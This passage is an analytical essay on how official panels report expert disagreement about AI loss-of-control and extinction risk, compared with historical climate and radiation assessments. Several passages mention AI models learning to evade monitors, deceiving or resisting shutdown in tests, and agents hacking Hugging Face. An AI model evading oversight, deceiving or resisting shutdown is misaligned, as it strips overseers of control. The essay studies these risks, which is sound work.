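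The report also includes reassuring evidence. The models of the time reliably failed at long tasks and often lost track of their own progress. They could not dependably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, and an AI system would probably have to pass them to copy itself beyond anyone's reach. According to the report, models that behave badly in the laboratory "typically fail in basic ways or are detected". The report came out five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so none of this evidence takes the attack into account.

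The section's overall judgment is that there is "still insufficient evidence" to determine whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a loss-of-control risk. This is a fair statement of the weight of evidence, and readers can learn from it that neither side has proved its case, and why.

But Bengio and colleagues rarely connect the evidence to the two views. The argument that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior gets a few words near the start of the section. Two pages later, the section reports that penalising models for evading oversight can teach them to evade the monitor instead of stopping, but it doesn't mention that this result bears directly on the skeptics' argument. The section also neglects the skeptics' best objections. It omits the argument by Richards and colleagues about AI's physical dependence on people. It cites a paper that compares research on AI "scheming"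 with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, a field remembered for scientists who read too much into what the animals did, but only for the point that researchers need more rigorous methods. If the comparison is apt, it weakens many of the experiments in the section.

The 2026 section is weakest on extinction itself, which it mentions twice without explaining how a loss of control would lead to it. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* acknowledged that researchers had laid out the pathways from loss of control to catastrophe "only" in "broad strokes". Both earlier editions also compared an irreversible loss of control to computer viruses, which have long been impossible to eradicate but have not made the internet collapse. Viruses are a poor analogy for a system that can plan, but they do show that a loss of control can be irreversible without being catastrophic.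 The 2026 section has neither passage. The closest it comes is listing "a lack of detailed threat modelling" among the evidence gaps, and few ministers will understand this to mean that nobody has worked out in detail how a loss of control would lead to extinction.

A coder using Boykoff and Boykoff's categories would classify the 2026 edition differently depending on how much text they coded at once. They would call the two sentences about extinction balanced, because these give both sides roughly equal attention. The eight pages as a whole present both sides but emphasise the danger, because most of the text describes how a loss of control could come about. That emphasis is partly unavoidable in a report about risks, which has to describe how a risk could arise even if its writers think it unlikely.

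### How likely, how soon and how bad?

Bengio and colleagues say that experts disagree about both how likely loss of control is and how severe it could be. They conclude that loss of control can "therefore be understood as a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially ...".

The "therefore" is not fully supported, because disagreement among experts makes a likelihood uncertain only if both sides have reasonable grounds, and the paragraph doesn't examine those grounds. In the conclusion, the writers also stay neutral on likelihood but adopt the high-risk view's description of severity, softened by "potentially". They could defend this, since even a skeptic might agree that losing control would be terrible. But an uncertain chance of an extreme loss makes expensive precautions look worthwhile, so readers who accept the summary have accepted part of the worried experts' argument.

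The 2026 description no longer mentions timing, which is probably a large part of what divides the experts. The January 2025 edition reported disagreement about the timing of a set of risks that included hacking, job losses and loss of control. Some experts thought such risks were "decades away", while others expected AI to cause society-wide harm within a few years. These positions call for different policies. An expert who thinks loss of control is decades away might support research now but oppose restrictions until much later. Under the 2026 wording, that person could belong to either group of experts.

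Each edition also explains the disagreement differently. In 2024, Bengio's team attributed it to different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, whether those steps will work and how fast AI will advance. The 2025 edition attributed it partly to the difficulty of interpreting the available evidence. The 2026 edition attributed it to disagreements about future capabilities, how AI systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. All three explanations could be partly right, and they are more useful than just saying that experts disagree, because they show a government what it would have to find out. But no edition supports its explanation with a study of why experts disagree. The 2026 edition cites one such study, Field's survey, but only as evidence that experts disagree, and doesn't mention its findings about the reasons.

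### One named dissent

The interim report ends with a page headed "Differing views". The 32 members of its advisory panel, nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, had seen a near-final draft, and those who still disagreed could have their objections noted. Only Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland did so. He complained that the tone was excessively negative, warning that the language could suggest that humanity's outlook was "bleak no matter what steps are taken" and that this might weaken the report's influence on policymakers. In a second note, Bengio's team recorded his request that future editions cover effects on education and democracy, and assessments of human rights.

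Seoighe's note records disagreement far more clearly than "some experts" would. Readers can see how many people objected, who they were and why, and that the objection wasn't about probabilities. Seoighe didn't claim that loss of control was implausible or that the writers had overstated the case for it, so nobody can fairly cite his note as support for the low-risk view.

The silence of the other 31 members doesn't show that they agreed with every sentence. They were advisers and didn't write the text. Some may have thought a public objection too much trouble, or may have already won the changes they wanted. The 2026 edition's table of contents has no section for differing views, and the introduction states only that contributors "differ on some points". Readers can't tell whether anyone on the panel objected to the passage about extinction.

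### Where the writers do weigh opinion

The Safety Report doesn't always treat expert opinion so cautiously. The interim report's chapter on jobs indicates which view is more common and how economists regard the extreme case. It says that many economists expect modest economic effects over the next decade, while some expect substantial ones within five to ten years, and that economists consider scenarios of a dramatic fall in demand for human labour "relatively fringe".

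The same report's section on loss of control has no comparable sentence. The writers might have thought that economists had a clearer majority view than AI researchers did, which is reasonable, but they cited no survey for "relatively fringe". The phrase may also have become outdated, since the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* used a milder word, "controversial", for similar claims. Its executive summary still stated that "many economists" expected new jobs to offset the losses, at least partly. The 2026 summary changed "many" to "some" and contrasted them with "others" who feared a large fall in employment and wages, without explaining the change. A weight-of-evidence statement without a source can therefore cause its own problems, because readers can't check it and later writers may drop it without saying why.

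In 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported the balance of expert opinion on at least one question about the future of AI, writing that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve". They also took a more rigorous approach, working with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities and with the OECD on four scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to faster progress. Bengio writes in his foreword that these should help policymakers understand the range of outcomes despite the uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute also ran the tournament on extinction risk, so the team had a partner with experience of eliciting the kind of estimates that the loss-of-control section lacks.

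The Safety Report also follows its account of the disagreement with advice, although it makes no specific policy recommendations. Its 2024 conclusion invokes the precautionary principle and describes "an urgent need" to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. The 2025 edition advises policymakers to consider how little time they might have if the risk is real, but also the cost of preparing and "the possibility that the risk will not materialise". The 2026 edition says policymakers working on the problem "must prepare for a risk whose likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain".

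The preparation the writers have in mind is mostly better testing, and decisions about how much access and authority to give AI systems. It is cheap enough to make sense even for a government that thinks the risk is small. The writers also warn that keeping AI out of critical settings could sacrifice benefits. A skeptic could object that a neutral account of expert opinion has led to the worried side's practical conclusion, but the objection would be stronger if the writers were asking for a halt to AI development.

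### Is it reasonable to leave out the weights?

In his 2024 foreword, Bengio defends recording disagreement because examining it can "stimulate the research needed to help clear the fog". The 2026 edition shows how this might work. If some experts think monitoring will catch dangerous behavior and others doubt it, researchers can build monitors and try to evade them, and governments know what to fund. An assessment that left out the disagreement would not show them which question is most useful to study.

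There are also respectable reasons not to print a percentage. The interim report warns that expert opinion "cannot replace" research, and a prominent percentage could easily be mistaken for a research finding. A survey that most researchers ignored, and that combined extinction with disempowerment, is a weak basis for a number that ministers will remember. Some contributors would probably have objected too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that extinction probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy, both contributed to the 2025 edition, according to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. Kapoor also helped write the 2026 edition, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. A team that included both them and Hinton would have struggled to agree on a headline figure.

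The first defence justifies only part of what the writers did. Researchers deciding what to study need the reasons for the disagreement, such as differing views on whether monitors work, but not the statement that "some" experts think one thing and "others" another. An assessment could drop that statement without losing anything of scientific value, or keep it and add the proportions.

The objection to reporting percentages is stronger. It is reasonable to cite the surveys as evidence of a disagreement without reporting their results, because reporting the results requires better data. Even with a low response rate, hundreds of researchers giving high estimates and hundreds giving low ones are enough to prove that the disagreement is real, but not to establish whether the whole field is split 50–50 or 25–75.

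In that case, the 2026 section should also have included a statement that nobody has reliably measured how many experts hold each view, but it has none. Without one, readers have to guess the proportions, and the words "some" and "others" give them no reason to guess anything other than a fairly even split. It would take an experiment to find out whether readers do guess that, and Koehler's results suggest only that the effect would be small.

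Summaries of the report also can't restore the missing information about how many experts hold each view. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, accurately reports that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control "vary widely". A lawyer who relies on it will know that experts disagree, but not whether the field is evenly split or only a handful of people differ from the rest.

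## Does reporting only what experts agree on avoid the problem?

A panel that reports only what its members agree on avoids describing expert disagreements unfairly by leaving them out. It can still create false consensus by dropping disputed findings or softening them until everyone accepts them. The UN's scientific panel on AI is a good test case because its mandate covers disagreements as well as consensus, and one of its chairs has explained how the members agreed on a text.

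### How 40 people agree on a report

The panel's members come from 37 countries and include physicists, doctors, economists, a philosopher and a journalist. They joined in February 2026 and wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half. At the launch on 1 July, co-chair Maria Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on", according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. She said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they "build toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim, because the most contested findings demand the most evidence and negotiation.

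The word "all" goes a little too far, since under the panel's disclaimer no member has to endorse every point. But the bargaining she describes has a predictable effect on any estimate of risk. Take again the invented panel of 100 experts, of whom 20 put the probability of extinction at 0.1%, 25 at 1%, 30 at 5%, 15 at 10% and ten at 50%. What they can jointly say depends on how many of them have to agree:

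| Experts who must agree | Highest "at least" they can state | Lowest "at most" they can state |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 90 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 75 | 1% | 5% |
| 51 | 5% | 5% |

If every member must agree, a panel can say only that the risk is at least its members' lowest estimate and at most their highest. Publishing both numbers would at least show readers how far apart the members were, but publishing only the lower one would let the least worried members limit how much concern the report could express. A simple majority rule moves both numbers to the median estimate, but then up to half the panel may disagree with the text.

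In practice, panels mostly bargain over wording, and they can easily end an argument by dropping the disputed claim or choosing a word that members understand differently. According to IEEE Spectrum, IPCC authors sometimes omit hotly debated items to get their main points across. As an example of ambiguous wording, someone who fears extinction and someone who fears a month without electricity can both sign a warning about "catastrophic outcomes".

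### What the UN panel left out

The main text of the United Nations report, like its executive summary, doesn't mention extinction. The panel lists malicious uses of AI, from fraud to biotechnology, among the things that could lead to "catastrophic outcomes", but doesn't say how bad an outcome has to be to count as catastrophic.

The panel gives more attention to loss of control. It writes that the risk of losing control of "one or more AI agents" grows significantly as systems gain agency, and that current oversight can't adequately manage that risk. It adds that developers' use of AI to write their code makes loss of control more likely, because systems that might eventually outsmart people are harder to control. It records no disagreement about either claim.

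Whether that is false consensus depends on what the panel means by "loss of control", which it never defines. If the phrase covers a few agents that engineers can shut down the next day, few experts would object, and something like this happened later the same month, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. But some experts dispute the risk in the stricter sense that Bengio and colleagues use, including the respondents to Field's survey who think people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Because the term is undefined, both groups can agree to the sentence, and readers can't tell which meaning the experts agreed to.

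Section 4.1 of the report, on evidence gaps, covers areas where the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". It has seven entries:

- economic growth and productivity
- jobs
- malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors
- the environment
- the AI supply chain
- whether governance instruments work
- effects on individuals and society

Loss of control isn't among the seven areas the panel lists. The closest entry is on biological weapons, where the panel says that the risk of intentionally created pandemics is poorly understood. The panel calls the seven areas examples, so it isn't claiming that the science of loss of control is settled. However, a research ministry that funded only the listed areas would support work on mineral supply chains and nothing on whether people can keep control of AI. The topics the panel names for its planned thematic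 briefs don't include loss of control either, although that list is also open-ended.

The panel was much less guarded about the economy. Its forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a full-automation scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold, real wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. It also records that some experts link recent election cases to AI-enabled interference, while others dispute this. So the need for agreement didn't stop members from including extreme scenarios or open disputes. A likely reason for the difference is that economists had published a model of full automation, in which wages collapse once more than about 80% of tasks are automated, whereas nobody has a comparable model of how a loss of control would lead to extinction.

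Some of the omissions make AI look more dangerous. At the launch, Bengio told reporters that some researchers think AI has plateaued and others expect its exponential progress to continue. He saw no evidence of a plateau but accepted that companies could "hit a wall" as soon as the next month. The panel's list of possible trajectories has no scenario in which progress stops. It starts with larger models and early agents and ends with "self-organizing and self-improving agents", and the panel treats shortages of energy and data only as obstacles to steady progress. Someone who thinks the risk is low because they expect AI to stall could fairly complain that the panel left out their main premise.

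The panel has some good defences. It says openly that it covers only some of the most pressing risks, and it had about six weeks to do its work. Its definition of "balanced" is a rule for evaluating empirical data, so it doesn't help with extinction, for which there is no such data.

The panel's mandate is a weaker defence. A reporter from the news agency AFP asked whether the panel should at least say that a certain direction "could be the end of humanity". Bengio answered that the panel gathers evidence and leaves recommendations to governments, because the truth gets distorted when scientists mix it with preferences. That is a good reason not to recommend a ban on advanced AI. But reporting that some experts think AI could end humanity and others don't isn't a recommendation, and this seems to be the kind of disagreement the panel is mandated to document.

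### Does agreement show that the panel is right?

Ressa said she was most surprised to learn that scientists from every region looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place". Agreement among such different people is sometimes strong evidence. In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, Mike Hulme, a geographer who studies the IPCC, cites three conditions that the philosopher Boaz Miller proposed for trusting such agreement: the experts apply common standards of evidence, different lines of evidence support the same conclusion, and the experts come from diverse social backgrounds.

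The UN panel easily meets the condition on diversity. It probably has more trouble with common standards, since a physicist, an economist and a journalist may disagree about what counts as evidence. On the second condition, several kinds of laboratory test suggest that AI systems sometimes deceive people or resist being switched off, but there are no independent lines of evidence about extinction that could converge. The panel's agreement is therefore good evidence that AI systems misbehave in tests, but almost no evidence about whether AI will cause extinction.

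Hulme also cites an experiment in which similarly qualified groups of experts analysed the same data and reached quite different conclusions. If that is normal, readers should be a little suspicious of a report that shows no disagreement on a hard question.

### When the IPCC left out fast-melting ice

The best-known complaint about false consensus in an official assessment is about sea level. In its 2007 summary for policymakers, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The range came from models of three main processes: seawater expanding as it warms, glaciers melting outside the polar regions, and ice sheets responding gradually.

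The models left out rapid changes in the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, which had already significantly affected sea level over the previous 15 years. In one example, a large section of Larsen B, a floating ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula, disintegrated between late January and early March 2002, and the glaciers behind it then flowed into the ocean faster. The models could not reproduce the collapse or the faster flow.

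Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had focused attention on expected outcomes and away from more extreme possibilities. In extracts reprinted by Grist, they point out that the IPCC's upper limit for sea-level rise this century was lower than in its previous assessment, and its range narrower. Policymakers received this more precise forecast just after observations had shown that scientists understood ice sheets less well than they had thought. The earlier summary had also given a figure for how much the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres, might contribute after 2100. The 2007 summary didn't mention that ice sheet.

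Oppenheimer and colleagues concede that the full chapters explained these limitations and that the summary acknowledged a larger contribution from ice was possible. But they complain that policymakers remember numbers and forget the caveats. They add that where the models failed, the IPCC could have asked experts for their judgments or extrapolated from observations.

A letter to *Science* the following January, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), accused them of "several misleading statements" over their suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. Their explanation of the cause can reasonably be disputed. They write that the ice sheet's omission "presumably" reflects a lack of consensus, which is an inference from the text rather than a record of the IPCC's discussions. Hulme attributes the controversy to uncertainties in different modelling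 strategies. A single careful author without a working model of ice sheets might also have left them out. Their evidence that the summary gave a misleading range is much stronger than their evidence that the search for consensus caused this.

They compare the sea-level forecasts with earlier forecasts of damage to the ozone layer. From 1974, researchers based their projections on reactions between gases. Most of them discounted other reactions that turned out to explain the ozone hole scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985. Assessments had also generally played down the possibility that these reactions mattered. If most researchers had discounted them, the assessments described majority opinion accurately, but the majority was wrong. A panel can therefore make this mistake even if it avoids false consensus.

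The comparison with the IPCC fits loss of control better than extinction. Fast-moving ice was already raising the sea when the IPCC left it out of its projected range, and AI agents were already breaking rules in tests when the UN panel left loss of control off its list of evidence gaps. The IPCC's critics were asking it to account for a process that scientists had observed, but critics of a panel on extinction can't ask for the same thing, because no one has observed AI causing human extinction.

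### Do scientists lean towards the undramatic?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) proposed a more general explanation in *Climate change prediction*. Scientists value restraint, objectivity, skepticism and moderation, so dramatic findings make them more uneasy than dull ones. Brysse and colleagues call the resulting tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They found that IPCC reports on physical science had under-predicted at least some key features of global warming, and had over-predicted less often. Their cases include ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

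The climate scientist James Hansen noticed something similar in the response to a 1978 paper by the glaciologist John Mercer, which warned that global warming could cause the West Antarctic ice sheet to disintegrate and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen (2007) recalls that scientists who called the paper alarmist seemed to gain authority, although it "was not obvious who was right on the science". He also believed that those who preached caution were better at getting research money. These are one person's recollections, and Hansen was himself one of the worried scientists.

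The under-prediction claim has critics too. When an opinion article in the New York Times claimed that scientists had badly underestimated climate change, Science Feedback, a site on which researchers check media coverage, asked several scientists to review it. Alexis Berg of Harvard replied that climate scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s, and that the article misrepresented this history. His objection counts heavily against the article's claim, but less against the narrower claim by Brysse and colleagues that scientists under-predicted some features of climate change. Their choice of cases is a bigger worry. Anyone who starts from famous surprises, such as the ozone hole, will tend to find forecasts that were too mild, because researchers pay less attention to predicted disasters that never happen. Oppenheimer also co-wrote both papers, so they aren't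 independent confirmation of each other.

If the tendency is real, it should affect a panel on AI at least as strongly, since no claim is more dramatic than human extinction. It would explain why the UN panel described deception in laboratory tests but stopped well short of extinction. But so would several other explanations, including a lack of time and a lack of evidence. We also can't infer the right estimate from the tendency. A cautious panel's forecast could be too low because of it, or about right because the dramatic claim is false.

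### The geneticists who hid their disagreement

The clearest case of a panel concealing a dispute comes from the 1950s, when governments were testing nuclear weapons and the public worried about fallout. The US National Academy of Sciences asked a group of geneticists how much radiation people could safely receive. In their 1956 report, *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, they presented a common position on questions such as how many mutations a given dose would probably cause. They withheld how much they disagreed about how to calculate their estimates and how uncertain those estimates were.

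John Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) reconstructs how the group weighed consensus against openness, and how concerns about credibility and authority shaped the decision. The blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes two of the reasons he considers for hiding disagreement in general. One is paternalism. Experts may think the public is better off hearing one voice, much as parents hide their quarrels about child-rearing from their children. The other is that experts who argue in public may lose their status as experts.

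The geneticists had reasons to recommend a single dose limit, but those reasons don't justify hiding how uncertain it was. A defender could say that officials who have to set a limit need one number, that a committee can accept a position jointly without every member believing it, and that everyone knows committees compromise. But an official choosing between a strict limit and a loose one would still want to know whether the experts' calculations differed by 10% or by a factor of ten.

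One case also can't show how often panels hide disputes, and the UN panel hasn't done quite the same thing, since its disclaimer warns readers that members may disagree with parts of the text. But the 1956 case shows that experts can hide a dispute because they want people to trust them, even when the dispute doesn't favour either side. Readers of the geneticists' report couldn't have told whether the missing estimates were higher or lower.

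Assessments can let members object on the record instead. The foreword to the IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, acknowledged "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate". According to Hulme, the IPCC's procedures also allow formal minority reports on its summaries for policymakers, but hardly anyone uses them. More recently, the IPCC asked its chapter authors to seek the "full range of views", without explaining exactly what that meant.

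Hulme's account suggests why a rule on dissent may achieve little by itself. The IPCC has presented consensus as the source of its authority, and its critics have accepted that premise. If a report is trustworthy because it is unanimous, a single dissenter is enough to discredit it, and anyone considering a minority report knows that opponents will use it that way. Some philosophers argue that credible minority views would increase trust by showing that the process was fair. Courts work like this, since a majority ruling is binding even when some judges dissent. But readers won't come to see dissent as normal if panels never publish any.

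### Agreeing on what to study

Experts who disagree about the probability of a disaster can still agree on what to investigate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports a high level of agreement. It grew out of a conference in May with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Its priorities on loss of control include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, clear red lines for dangerous capabilities, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

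They acknowledge that loss-of-control risk assessment is "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical ...". The UN panel could have corrected the omission in its section on evidence gaps with a similar sentence, without taking a side on extinction.

A calculation with invented figures shows why experts can agree on research more easily than on probability. Suppose a loss of control would cost $10 trillion. A new testing method costs $50 million and has a 1% chance of preventing a loss of control that would otherwise happen. A pause in AI development costs $200 billion and has a 50% chance of preventing it.

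| | Expert who puts the risk at 0.1% | Expert who puts the risk at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of the testing method ($50 million) | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Expected benefit of the pause ($200 billion) | $5 billion | $500 billion |

Both experts would support the testing method even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100, but only the worried one would support the pause. They may even expect opposite results from the tests, since the less worried expert hopes they will reassure everyone and the other expects them to reveal a problem.

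The Singapore Consensus is therefore not evidence that experts agree AI is likely to escape human control. Readers could easily think it is, because the title includes the word "consensus" and the document discusses loss of control. The agreement on priorities also has limits. Casper and Mindermann describe several rounds of written and spoken feedback but no vote. People who travel to a conference on AI safety already think the subject is worth studying. Agreeing is also easy when a list has no ranking, because nobody has to give up a favourite topic to make room for someone else's. The agreement would be better evidence of shared priorities if the participants had divided a fixed budget among the topics.

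### Which view does silence help?

When a panel leaves extinction out of its report, the omission will usually favor the low-risk view. An official who reads a long account of AI's dangers, from deepfakes to water use, and finds nothing about extinction may reasonably conclude that experts don't take it seriously. Nobody seems to have tested this on officials, and some readers will know from the news that the risk is disputed. But an official who relies on the report can't tell whether the panel rejected the possibility, couldn't agree on it or never discussed it.

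Leaving out doubts about a danger has the opposite effect. The UN panel's readers learn that the risk of losing control is growing, but not that some experts consider the risk controllable or that some researchers think progress may stop. These omissions favor the high-risk view, whereas the report's omissions on extinction favor the low-risk view. Critics could therefore accuse the report of bias in either direction, depending on which subject they looked at.

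A panel is right to omit a claim if nobody has offered decent reasons for it. The UN panel would struggle to defend its silence on extinction this way, because many published researchers, and one of its own chairs, take the possibility seriously.

The effect on policy also depends on what governments do when they have no agreed finding. Most let companies train and release AI models without first proving them safe, so leaving out a disputed danger generally changes nothing, which suits people who think the risk is negligible. If governments licensed AI models the way they license medicines, developers would need evidence of safety before a release. A panel that reported only what all its members accepted could offer little reassurance, because the most worried members would not agree to it, and leaving out disputed claims would then favour the high-risk view.

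## Does an official report give a minority view official standing?

When a panel leaves a minority view out of its report, governments have no official text to quote in its favour. When a panel includes the view, an official can write that the experts were divided without ever looking at the dissenters' evidence. The worry about official standing is a worry about three steps:

1. A view enters an official report.
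2. Other people cite the report for the view instead of citing the view's own evidence.
3. A government acts, or puts off acting, on that basis.

Even when all three steps happen, the report may have made no difference. A minister who has already decided to wait will quote whatever supports waiting, so the test is whether the government would have done the same without the report. Two disputes about radiation and one about climate change have gone on long enough for this test to be useful.

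### The committee whose chairman dissented

In 1976 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked the National Academy of Sciences for current information on how low doses of radiation affect people. The Academy gave the job to a committee that included geneticists, epidemiologists and radiation specialists. The epidemiologist Edward Radford chaired it from 1977. Its report, *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980), usually called BEIR III after the committee's initials, lists 23 members, two of whom died before it came out.

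The members could not agree about the risk of cancer. They had enough data on people who had received high doses but little on the low doses that most people might receive, so they had to choose a formula for estimating the risk at low doses from the data on high ones. In a linear model, the number of extra cancers is proportional to the dose. In a quadratic model, it is proportional to the square of the dose, so it falls much faster as the dose gets smaller. A linear-quadratic model adds the two.

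Invented figures show why the choice mattered. Suppose that a dose of 100 units causes 1,000 extra cancers in some population, and that the linear-quadratic model attributes half of them to each of its two terms:

| Model | Extra cancers at dose *D* | At 100 units | At 10 units | At 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10*D* | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Linear-quadratic | 5*D* + 0.05*D*² | 1,000 | 55 | 5.05 |
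| Quadratic | 0.1*D*² | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

All three formulas fit the high-dose observation perfectly, but at a dose of one unit the linear model predicts 100 times as many cancers as the quadratic one. A panel assessing AI would face a harder extrapolation, from misbehaviour in tests to human extinction, and nobody has proposed a formula for it.

The Academy released a first version in May 1979. At the press conference, Radford presented the committee's findings, and then another member, Harald Rossi of Columbia University, offered a considerably lower estimate. The Academy soon learned that many members thought the cancer section did not reflect the committee's range of opinion. It stopped distributing the report, and a smaller group rewrote the section to include all three models.

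Radford and Rossi still refused to endorse the result. Radford wanted the linear model, which gives the highest risk at low doses, and Rossi wanted the quadratic one, which gives the lowest. The Academy included their dissenting statements without reviewing or editing them, and added a notice that it neither endorsed the statements nor took responsibility for them.

The Academy's president, Philip Handler, explained the year's delay in a letter to the head of the EPA. He did not want readers to come away with "the false impression of a clear consensus where none exists". He told the agency it could use the linear estimates if it wanted to be cautious or the linear-quadratic ones if it wanted the scientists' best judgment, and that "other considerations" might lead it to the quadratic ones.

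This letter gave both minority views official standing. An EPA official who wanted looser limits could have cited the Academy's president in support of Rossi's preferred model without reading Rossi. But that standing came from the letter and the main text, which presented all three models as legitimate options. The dissenting statements carried much less authority because the Academy had disowned them in print.

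It is hard to call this false balance, because Handler identified the model that best represented scientific judgment and explained that the data could not settle the matter. He did not say how many members preferred each model, only that "many" preferred the linear-quadratic model and "others" preferred one of the alternatives. The two refusals don't show how many either, because a member could prefer the linear model and still think the report fair enough to endorse.

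The Academy's 1990 report on the subject, BEIR V, used a linear model for cancers other than leukaemia, which was much closer to Radford's position than to Rossi's. By then researchers had followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for another decade and recalculated their radiation doses, so new data probably helped Radford's view more than his printed dissent did.

### The committee that included its critics by design

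Britain took a different approach in 2001, when Michael Meacher, then environment minister, set up the Committee Examining Radiation Risks of Internal Emitters (CERRIE) to consider whether official models underestimated the danger of radioactive material that people breathe in or swallow. He wanted the committee to have a wide range of views, and its 12 members included people from the nuclear industry, the national radiation agency, universities and environmental groups. Two of them, Richard Bramhall of the Low Level Radiation Campaign and Chris Busby of the environmental consultancy Green Audit, had proposed hypotheses that the others were expected to examine.

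*Minority Report of CERRIE*, a summary of their position, claims that the official models underestimate the risk by a factor of at least 100 and possibly 1,000. One of their arguments was Busby's "second event" theory, in which a first hit of radiation makes some cells unusually sensitive and a second hit soon afterwards does the damage. The committee paid an outside expert to review the experiments. He found that most of the evidence was against the theory, though he couldn't rule it out completely.

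The other ten members rejected the claim of a very large error but accepted that the risk estimates were uncertain, in some cases by more than a factor of ten in either direction. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, almost half of the committee held a milder minority view. They thought that new biological findings, such as damage in cells that radiation had not hit, already had implications for safety standards, and they wanted the government to consider precautions. The dispute with Bramhall and Busby got most of the attention. The many AI researchers who put the chance of extinction at a few per cent could also get less attention, since they are less vocal than people who expect extinction or call it nonsense.

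The committee agreed to put a dissenting statement by Bramhall and Busby in its report, but three months of negotiation over the wording failed. Government lawyers reportedly warned all 12 members that anyone the statement defamed could sue them. The committee left the statement out, saying that the drafts contained factual errors and did not properly identify the reasons for the disagreement. The two critics withdrew their support and, before the official report came out, published Bramhall, Busby and Dorfman (2004), *CERRIE Minority Report 2004*, with a foreword by Meacher, who had left the government in 2003.

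Each side blamed the other. The dissenters complained in their summary of "last minute intimidation by Government lawyers". COMARE's *Ninth Report* (2004), by the standing committee that advises the British government on radiation and health, criticises the two members for writing a lengthy report of their own instead of adding their objections point by point. COMARE isn't neutral, because it had doubts about the exercise from the start and disliked having a minister pick the members. Still, its chairman attended every meeting as an observer, and he reported that the members with the most extreme views never changed them.

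The government did not adopt the minority's estimates, but COMARE had them tested. It asked two researchers to study people who had taken in a lot of radioactive material: plutonium workers at Sellafield in England, workers at the Mayak plant in the former Soviet Union, and villagers on the Techa River, into which Mayak discharged its waste. If the official models were wrong by a factor of several hundred, these people should have had several hundred times the cancer risk per unit of dose found in the atomic bomb survivors, whose exposure was mostly external.

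For leukaemia, the central estimates ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 times the risk in the bomb survivors. The highest upper limit was 14.3, from Sellafield, where the researchers had no separate figures for internal doses. In the Mayak and Techa River groups, where the data were better suited to the question, no upper limit was above 5.7. COMARE concluded that the results from these two groups ruled out errors of several hundred times, and it advised the government that an uncertainty of about tenfold was reasonable.

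The minority report received some official attention abroad. Records of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2004), show that a minister asked the country's radiation institute to examine it, even though he had already received advice that CERRIE's main report did not change the assessed risk to Ireland from Sellafield. Members of a British government committee had written the minority report, which may have helped it get this attention. But the minister was asking scientists to check the evidence, not citing the report to avoid checking it.

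COMARE thought that CERRIE had worked "very well" at exposing controversial issues but had failed to reach consensus. It compared CERRIE with an earlier, cheaper exercise for the Food Standards Agency, in which industry and environmental groups had set out their disagreements and the research that might resolve them. CERRIE's members had to do the same and also try to agree.

### The report that dissenters wrote by themselves

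Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA must regulate a pollutant once it finds that the pollutant endangers public health or welfare, as the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) explains. The agency made such an "endangerment finding" for greenhouse gases in 2009. In 2025 the Trump administration set out to repeal it.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five scientists to review the evidence: John Christy and Roy Spencer, who measure atmospheric temperatures from satellites; the climate scientist Judith Curry; the physicist Steven Koonin; and the economist Ross McKitrick. The Department of Energy (2025) published their report on 29 July. The five concluded that warming caused by carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, that aggressive efforts to cut emissions may be misdirected, and that American policy would have an undetectably small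 direct effect on the global climate.

Wright's stated aim was "to provide clarity and balance", according to the Cato Institute, a think tank whose energy director helped create the report. He thought many people had an exaggerated or incomplete view of climate change. The five authors had real credentials, and some had taken part in mainstream assessments. Christy had been a lead author of the IPCC's 2001 report, and McKitrick had been an expert reviewer for three later ones.

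Their report acquired official standing before the public had seen it. E&E News' *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA* points out that the EPA's proposed repeal said the agency had "reviewed and relied upon" a draft dated 27 May. The proposal and the report then came out together. The Department of Energy's *Notice of availability* (2025), which invited public comments, still called the report a draft. The EPA had therefore used the report to argue that climate science was too uncertain to support the 2009 finding while the department was still asking other scientists whether it was correct.

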